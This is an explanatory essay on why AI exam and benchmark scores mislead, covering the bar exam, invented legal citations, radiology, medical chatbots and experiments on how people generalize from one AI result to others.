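*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) explains why a test that works for people can fail for a model. An exam can cover a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. If the questions catch all of these misunderstandings, anyone who answers them correctly must understand the concept. But a model may misunderstand it in a way that no person would, answer every question correctly and still be unable to use the concept. The researchers call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

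"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined a concept correctly about 94% of the time, but when they did, they still failed around 40% of the time to produce or edit an example of it. One model explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and the concepts were not legal ones, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how today's models handle contracts. The argument about exams applies at any failure rate, as long as a model's mistakes differ from the human mistakes that the examiners had in mind.

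Tests designed for AI often have weaknesses of their own. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, and many were meant to measure something with no agreed definition, such as reasoning. The bar exam is more carefully designed than most of these benchmarks, but it was designed for human candidates.

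### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

A model can also score well because its training data included test material, which is called *contamination*. Narayanan and Kapoor found strong signs of this in programming. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, could regularly solve easy problems that a competition website had published before 5 September of that year, but none published after 12 September.

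OpenAI checked for contamination by taking three random 50-character strings from each exam question and searching the training data for them. It found no matches for the bar exam. The method is weak because it would miss a question that appeared with different names and numbers. Still, contamination probably does not explain the bar result. The essays and performance tests came from July 2022, after the training data ended, and people have to buy the multiple-choice questions. Narayanan and Kapoor treated the bar exam as a likely exception among OpenAI's tests.

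Their broader point survives, because a model can benefit from similar questions without having seen the exact ones. Any two bar exam questions, they argue, resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. Practising on thousands of old questions may therefore raise a model's score by much more than it improves the model's legal work. (The same is true of people who take cramming courses, but they also have to get through law school.)

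### What the scores got right

Exam scores reflected real progress from one model to the next. By Martínez's own estimate, GPT-3.5 was at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 was at the 62nd. The performance tests are the best evidence that GPT-4 did more than recall what it had memorized, because candidates have to rely on the materials supplied, even where these contradict real law. Katz and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to struggle with this, but it scored 4.2 out of 6, compared with 2.8 for ChatGPT. In a marriage case, ChatGPT applied the wrong state's law, while GPT-4 chose the right one and gave reasonable arguments for it.

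In an early trial on realistic legal tasks, GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), a randomized trial of two newer tools, OpenAI's o1-preview and the legal research product Vincent AI, found that both clearly improved quality. Readers who took the bar exam result to mean that AI would soon be useful to lawyers were right. The exam was a reasonable way to compare models, but it was a poor guide to whether any of them could work without a lawyer checking the output.

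### Invented citations

Language models sometimes make up court cases, complete with names, dates and quotations. This is the best-known failure of AI in legal work, and the bar exam hardly tests for it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them in June 2023, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

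*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 court decisions involving AI hallucinations by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves. In the UK, where Charlotin's coverage is thinner than in the US, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October.

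The numbers are now falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, and does not think invented citations are a major problem overall. Meanwhile, AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases has therefore probably fallen faster than the count. But courts may rule months after a filing, and mistakes that nobody notices never enter the database.

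Legal research companies try to keep their software from making things up by having it search real legal documents first and base its answer on what it finds. This helps, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which such tools still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time in 2024 tests. In the later trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, students using Vincent AI, which works this way, made about as many such errors as students using no AI, while o1-preview introduced some new ones.

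Some mistakes are also harder to spot than an invented case. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who cited real cases but attributed false quotations to them. When he learned of the mistake, he removed the quotation marks but did not fix his wrong description of the courts' decisions. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI.

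Martínez worried that publicity about the 90th percentile would lead lawyers and the public to trust GPT-4 with work it could not do, but he offered no evidence that it had. The publicity cannot have misled the lawyers in *Mata*, the leading case, because they filed their brief on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI announced the score. One of them told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could make up cases. In Britain in 2026, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case that reportedly came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Someone can copy a search result without having any opinion about how well AI does in law exams. General trust in fluent, official-looking text explains these cases better than belief in an exam score. The score may still have influenced some of the other lawyers,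 but a count of court decisions cannot show why each of them trusted the software.

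## Medicine: exam scores, scan reading and patients

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. Hinton was one of the leading experts in the technology. Four years earlier, he and two students had built a neural network that won a major contest in recognising objects in photographs, which did much to start the boom in deep learning.

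The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected, including the AI researchers Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio. Gans found the argument compelling too. He now separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over the reading of scans, from his advice to stop training people. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and what insurers will pay for.

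### Reading scans

Deep learning did turn out to work well on scans. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared over 700 AI models for radiology, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Knowable Magazine credits Hinton with getting this part of his forecast right, saying that AI now matches or exceeds human radiologists.

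That is true of particular tasks. Most of the models Mousa describes look for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT scan. About 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American imaging. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data. Developers also tend to leave blurred images and disputed diagnoses out of the training data, so the models learn mostly from cases that doctors find easy. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

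By 2016, breast screening had already shown that a good result in a trial may not carry over to ordinary clinics. In the 1990s, radiologists did better in trials when a simple program marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved such software in 1998, and by 2010 American clinics were using it for about 74% of mammograms. But in an analysis of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that had adopted it performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Those programs were far cruder than deep learning, so their failure is weak evidence about how well later systems can read a scan.

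### The rest of the job

Radiologists are busier than ever. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that their number in the United States rose by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023, while imaging volume grew even faster. Estimates of the increase in radiologists vary with the period and the data. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives about 12% from 2010 to 2022, only just ahead of population growth, with the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans rising from 11.1 to 11.5.

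Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and their caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The share of radiologists who leave the profession each year has more than doubled, but the American College of Radiology (ACR) suspects burnout is the cause. Hospitals are short of other imaging staff too. The San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 of the technologists who take the scans, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

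One reason is that reading scans is only part of the work. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent more of it supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and checking whether colleagues had ordered the right scan. (The figure must be much higher for those who work remotely and do little except read.)

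Another reason is that people order more scans when scans become cheaper or quicker. Suppose reading takes 36% of the time a radiologist spends on each case, and AI halves it. Each case then takes 82% as long, so one radiologist can handle 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as many. The 25% growth in caseloads would more than offset that 22% gain. If AI did all the reading and the other work stayed the same, one radiologist could handle 1/0.64, or 1.56, times as many cases. That 56% gain is still smaller than the 60% growth in American imaging per insured patient between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals were replacing film with faster digital systems.

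Hinton now gives much the same explanation. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it a "bad prediction" because he had not allowed for the growth in scans and had not known what radiologists do. His idea of the job came from a former student who did not much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. So Hinton had generalized from one unusual radiologist to the profession, as well as from interpreting scans to the whole job.

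Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but does not know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists. The past decade cannot settle that question, partly because the rules have protected radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. The number of radiologists therefore reflects what hospitals did, which may differ considerably from what the software could have done.

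The advice to stop training was still bad. Someone who started a radiology residency in 2016 would have finished in about 2022, during a shortage. By 2020, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette, many American medical students had decided that the specialty was too risky, though it is hard to tell how many had Hinton in mind. In his defence, *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* estimates that radiologists practise for about 35 years, so someone who ignored him in 2016 may have to work alongside AI into the 2050s.

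### Giving radiologists good predictions

If AI reads scans better than most radiologists, its predictions seem certain to help them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from the X-ray alone or with the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

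The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a standard measure, meaning that when it compared a patient who had a condition with one who did not, it gave the patient with the condition a higher probability 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its estimates and the radiologists' would have scored 0.88. But seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, and it made them about 4% slower. The radiologists were more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI was not given.

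The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to its own, reducing the average gap by 18.3%. This helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes best explained the pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

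The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, can leave a radiologist worse off than having no advice at all, whereas giving too little weight to good advice only loses some of its benefit. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist and an AI each put one patient's chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they had independent evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both had noticed the same shadow, the AI's agreement would add nothing and the probability would still be 80%.

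The radiologists underused the system even though they had good reason to trust it. Before starting, they read how it compared with radiologists in earlier research, looked at fifty examples of its output and passed a comprehension test. Only 16% of those who answered a survey afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Their underuse is closer to undergeneralization than overgeneralization. But a hospital manager who bought the software because it beats most radiologists, and expected the hospital's radiologists to improve by a similar amount, would be overgeneralizing from the program to the people using it.

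A later analysis softened the result slightly. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) included 15 findings instead of the two that Agarwal and colleagues concentrated on, and found average accuracy of 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more from AI when compared with others who were equally well calibrated (whose confidence matched their accuracy equally closely), and better calibrated radiologists gained more when compared with others who were equally accurate.

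People may also learn to use such a system over time, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. The number of scans each radiologist handled per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists might have agreed with the AI more often because they stopped checking its findings, not because their judgment improved, and the study was not a randomized trial. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that radiologists cannot benefit from AI.

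Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it is usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI advice, unless radiologists learn to combine that advice properly with their own judgment. The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI partly divided the work in this way. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI sorted the mammograms by risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the lower-risk scans and two read the riskiest, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Results published in 2025 showed 29% more cancers detected in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms. This is much stronger evidence for AI in screening than any contest between a model and a panel of doctors, because the trial tested the whole system on real patients.

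### From licensing exams to patients

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and health services are exploring chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. Passing the exam suggests that a model has the knowledge to help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomized study of whether members of the public could get that help.

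Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide what to do about their symptoms. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, the doctors agreed on the best of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

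The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. When scoring the conditions named, they counted an answer as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | No significant difference from people using the models |

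In the paper, the control group's odds of naming a condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of people using the models. If the model users had succeeded in 34.5% of cases, the highest possible figure, the control group would have succeeded in about 48%. So people with a chatbot did worse at naming a condition than people without one, although the same chatbots could do it almost every time when given the full scenario.

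The models did much less well at choosing a response. On their own they were right 56.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so there was less correct advice for users to miss. Choosing the right response probably matters more to patients than naming the condition, since someone with a dangerous headache needs to go to hospital whether or not they can name the cause.

### Where the information was lost

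On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the whole scenario. Users included a relevant condition in their final answers at most 34.5% of the time. In at least a third of all cases, the model named a relevant condition but the user's final answer included none.

The first loss occurred partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 the opening message lacked necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. Patients also leave things out with doctors because they do not know which symptoms matter, but doctors learn to ask. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark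 room.

Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a poor clue when the model has been given only part of the case, though it is a reasonable one from a doctor who knows the case.

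Exam scores did not predict how well people did with the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models simulating patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and their results showed no relationship to how hard people found each scenario. Testing chatbots on simulated patients is cheap, but it leaves out the mistakes that caused most of the failures.

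The study's participants were not ill, and describing symptoms from a written scenario is different from feeling them. A frightened patient might give more detail, or less. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which people can often identify with a search engine. Despite these limits, Bean and colleagues begin a summary for general readers by saying that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". This goes further than their experiment, which tested three models from 2024 and found that they named conditions well when given all the facts. Judging every chatbot by those three would be overgeneralizing from a failure.

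### Newer models and better arrangements

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now far out of date. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but left open whether people would get better results from them. More medical knowledge alone could not help much with naming conditions, because the old models already named them correctly 94.9% of the time. To close the gap, a newer model would have to ask about missing symptoms and make its main recommendation hard to overlook. Both seem quite achievable, but an exam score would not show whether a model does either, so developers need to test it with people.

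GPT-4o, one of the three models in the study, did better in a setup that required less of the user. In 2025, OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic company Penda Health tested an assistant based on it during nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The assistant checked clinicians' electronic notes as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes. A trained clinician had already asked the questions and written down the answers, and could judge whether a warning made sense. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and there was no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards.

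Hinton's forecast left out the rest of a radiologist's job, including the extra scans that faster reading would bring. People who infer from licensing exam scores that a model can help patients overlook what the patient has to do. An exam question states the relevant facts clearly, and the test ends once the model has chosen an answer. But a person at home with a headache has to work out what to mention, and then decide whether to call an ambulance.

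## Experiments on what people infer from one answer or one task

People who read about Deep Blue or GPT-4 already had opinions about AI and many other sources of information, so it is hard to tell how much any one headline result changed their minds. Researchers can measure this in an experiment by asking people what they think an AI can do, showing them one thing it did, and asking again.

### From one answer to another question

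The *human generalization function* is the rule by which people revise their belief about one question after seeing an AI answer another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write it as

b(x | x′, f)

Here f is the model, x′ is a question that someone has seen it answer, and x is another question. The value of b, between 0 and 1, is the person's estimate of the chance that the model will answer x correctly. Before the person saw the answer to x′, the estimate was b(x | f), so the effect of seeing it is

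Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Suppose someone gives a model a 60% chance of solving an elementary maths problem, then raises that to 80% after seeing it solve a college physics problem. Δ, the change in their estimate, is 0.2. The same person may learn nothing from the physics answer about the model's knowledge of Japanese literature, in which case Δ for a literature question is 0.

To measure Δ, the researchers took 16,347 questions from two widely used benchmarks. The questions covered 79 tasks, from law and chemistry to tracking footballers' positions after some of them swap. People on the survey site Prolific estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person judged 15 pairs of questions, and the researchers collected 18,972 judgments in all.

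When the researchers chose the pairs at random, most people did not change their estimate. This counts against the simplest version of the overgeneralization hypothesis, in which any correct answer makes a model seem cleverer at everything, although leaving an estimate alone is also the easiest response in a 12-minute survey. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise pairs that did change people's estimates, and used more and more of these pairs as the survey went on. The full set of judgments therefore contains many more changed estimates than random pairs would have produced.

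People's inferences followed a pattern. When the researchers gave BERT one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, it identified the one that had about 81% of the time. A prediction based only on whether the model's first answer was correct would have been right 60% of the time. Some participants explained their reasoning, and one wrote, "This question is just math, it should know".

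Wrong answers changed people's expectations more often than right answers did. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT's predicted chance that a person would revise their estimate averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. These figures measure how often people would revise their estimates, not by how much. In one example, seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about colour would hardly affect what people expected of it on a hard chemistry question, but seeing it get the colour question wrong probably would. This difference need not be a bias, because someone who already expects a right answer learns more from a mistake.

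Some of the mistaken inferences were ones almost anybody would have made. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered a question about one player's position after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question about another player, but it got that question wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether people are better at predicting other people than at predicting language models. Participants saw an answer without being told whether it came from a person or an AI. When they felt sure that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. For language models, their confidence had no clear relationship to accuracy. The test was small, with 585 pairs of questions drawn only from school chemistry and logic puzzles, but the result fits the idea that people judge AI by a rule that works better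 for people.

### How a better model can give worse results

A wrong inference does harm when it affects what people ask a model to do. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic, and the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and each user tries a model before deciding what to use it for.

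| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 right | 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 right | 100 right |
| What the user decides to ask | Arithmetic only | All three |
| Result | 100 right out of 100 | 200 right out of 300 |

Model B is at least as good as model A on every question, but only model B's user gets wrong answers. After seeing model B do advanced calculus, the user assumes that it can do easier calculus too, and gets a wrong answer a third of the time.

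Model B's user also gets 100 more right answers, so which user does better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts c points, model A's user scores 100 and model B's user scores 200 − 100c. Model B's user does worse when c is greater than 1, that is, when a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. This is very likely when someone asks for the dose of a drug, though unlikely when they ask for party ideas.

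How harmful a mistake would be also determines how confident a user should be before asking. Asking is worthwhile if b > c(1 − b), or equivalently, if b > c/(1 + c). The user therefore needs to be more than 50% confident if c is 1, 90% if c is 9, and 99% if c is 99.

Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models at several of these thresholds. For each pair of questions, they used BERT to estimate how confident people would be after seeing the model's first answer, and then checked whether it got the second question right. A right answer added b to the model's score, and a wrong one added c(1 − b), so a model scored well if people expected its successes and doubted its mistakes. The researchers then divided by the highest score possible, which puts every model on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for four of the eight:

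| Threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 70B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds. At 99% it had the worst, and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, had the best. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model may do worse on the questions people choose to ask it.

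The table only weakly supports that conclusion. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people would have given it roughly a 62% chance of being right on those questions, compared with 61% for Alpaca. That difference is tiny for a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and the table gives no margins of error.

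Dividing by the highest possible score also means a model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. Each of GPT-4's mistakes was slightly more likely to mislead people, but it made fewer of them, so a cautious user could still have been better off with GPT-4. Nobody in the study decided whether to use a model, because BERT supplied the beliefs and a formula turned them into decisions. The example of the imaginary calculus models proves that a better model can give worse results, but the figures for real models do not establish that this happened. Much stronger AI systems have long since replaced all eight real models.

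### From one task to another

Vafa and colleagues' participants saw a single answer before each judgment. Regular users see many answers, which should help them learn what a system is good at. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people learn this. Its 203 participants answered sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI. The researchers picked language models whose scores matched those of the human partners on each topic, so both kinds of partner had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

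Some participants never found out how their partner had done. On average, they expected an AI partner to get 3.0 more questions right than they did themselves, and a human partner to get 0.8 more.

The other participants saw their partner's real score after every set, and after 16 sets they had noticed that it was better at some topics than others. They still thought an AI's scores on different topics were much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar.

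This mistake was clearest among participants with a weak AI partner. After the first round of scores, they overgeneralized from a failure and lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their estimates for maths and video games were already too low. By the end, their estimates for different topics were still too close together, which can happen when people assume too high a correlation between topics. They therefore underrated the AI where it was strongest and overrated it where it was weakest.

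*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* cites this experiment on how people view AI agents. The finding is about one agent's abilities in different subjects and does not show that people fail to distinguish one agent from another.

Trivia topics have a lot in common, so some carry-over between them is likely. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used less similar tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The 240 participants did ten rounds of each task in random order. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The researchers had written the AI's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel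 and 90% on pictures.

Participants' estimates of how often the AI was right partly carried over from one task to the next. If one participant's estimate at the end of a task was 10 points higher than another's, their starting estimate in the next task was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4 in a simpler one. So someone who finished the picture task thinking the AI was right 80% of the time would start the grammar task with an estimate 9 to 13 points higher than someone who had finished at 50%.

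Part of this link could reflect personality, since some people trust machines more than others do, whatever the task. Each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting belief in an analysis that left out participants' stated beliefs. Personality cannot explain that, because the order of the tasks was random, so at least some of the carry-over must be real.

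Carry-over affects what people do as well as what they say. A 10-point higher belief in the AI's ability raised the odds that a participant would let it answer by roughly a fifth, even after the researchers accounted for participants' confidence in their own ability.

### Is carrying a belief over a mistake?

Biswas and colleagues are too strict in saying that a rational person would carry nothing over because the tasks are unrelated. Participants knew that one AI was doing all three tasks, and a system that is careless with grammar may well be careless with train times. Carrying nothing over is right only if AI systems' abilities at the two tasks have a correlation of 0. If the correlation were 0.3 or 0.4, a carry-over of 3 or 4 points in 10 would be about right. The experiment cannot show the true correlation, because the researchers chose the AI's accuracy themselves.

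This choice made carry-over misleading. After the task with 90% accuracy, the next task had either 30% or 60%, an average of 45%. After the task with 30%, the next averaged 75%. High accuracy on one task therefore predicted lower accuracy on the next, but participants had no way of knowing this.

Participants also learned too slowly within each task, where the evidence was directly relevant. Biswas and colleagues compared participants' estimates with those given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Applying the rule requires knowing how firmly people hold their first estimate, so the researchers asked participants what they would think after one more right answer or one more wrong one.

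Suppose a participant gives the AI a 60% chance of being right, and is as confident in that estimate as if they had already seen nine answers. By Bayes' rule, one right answer should raise the estimate by (1 − 0.6)/10, or 4 points, and one wrong answer should lower it by 0.6/10, or 6 points. On average, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have, so this participant would go up by about 2 points or down by about 3.

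These participants undergeneralized from the task at hand, needing about twice as much evidence as they should have. This makes carry-over more harmful, because a mistaken first impression from the previous task takes longer to correct. Real users may be even slower to correct it, because they seldom see the right answer immediately after each question.

### From one system to others

Drawing a conclusion about "AI" in general from a headline goes further than any of these inferences, because it extends from one system to others. Most experiments on this are about failures. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on what happens when a government's AI makes a mistake.

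In the first experiment, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas. The state had recalculated the home care she needed and cut it from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had done this, as it had in reality, and the other half read that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Among people who worked or had trained in technology, a similar story about false accusations of benefit fraud produced ratings of 5.30 and 4.78.

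People generalize one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalize one person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues call this *algorithmic transference* and think it happens because algorithms seem more alike than people do. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people. How much participants knew about AI, measured by a 16-question test, made no difference to how far they generalized.

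In another experiment, some participants also read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. Ratings also fell, from 5.39 to 4.30, when participants learned that the second algorithm would only assist a human official, who would make the final decision. The message about contractors comes close to telling people not to generalize, but the result shows that they will distinguish between systems if someone gives them a reason to.

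Every group in the main experiments read about a failure, so the results cannot show how much the story changed participants' views. Participants may already have expected more mistakes from an algorithm. Longoni and colleagues reply that a general dislike of algorithms would have kept the ratings high even when participants read that the algorithms were different. That is a fair point, but asking participants for their estimates before the story, as Vafa and colleagues did, would have settled the matter.

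The paper's title calls the effect overgeneralizing, but whether that is right depends on how similar the systems are. Longoni and colleagues have a good case for government software in the United States, because agencies build their own systems or buy them from various companies. Chatbots are different because a small number of models power a huge range of apps under different brand names, as *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* points out. If two apps run on the same model, a failure in one is good evidence about the other, but users often can't tell which apps share a model.

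*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four more experiments in which people generalized AI errors more widely than human ones, but offers a different explanation, which is that people apparently think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. This belief would explain why someone expects a program to repeat its own mistake. It less obviously explains why they would expect the same mistake from a different program, unless they also think programs are much alike.

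Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied unrelated algorithms in *One Bad Apple*. According to Biswas and colleagues, participants who worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks became less willing to use the others after one performed badly. Richardson and colleagues suggest that a bad experience weakens people's sense of what humans and AI can achieve together, which then affects how they treat the next algorithm. If so, one algorithm's failure can put people off using another even when they know the two are unrelated.

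Distrust that spreads from one algorithm to another can also do harm. Longoni and colleagues asked parents and people expecting a child whether they would apply for a family benefit if they needed it. One group read about a faulty algorithm in another state and was asked about applying if their own state used an algorithm to calculate the benefit. The other group read about a faulty official and was asked about applying if their state used a person. The algorithm group was less willing to apply, averaging 3.97 on a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", compared with 2.93 for the other group. These are only stated intentions, but a family that didn't apply for this reason could lose money because of a mistake in a program that had never handled its claim.

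### Do successes spread too?

Seeing an AI system succeed can raise people's expectations of that same system. In Vafa and colleagues' survey, people raised their estimates after some of the correct answers, and Biswas and colleagues' participants carried both good and bad impressions into the next task.

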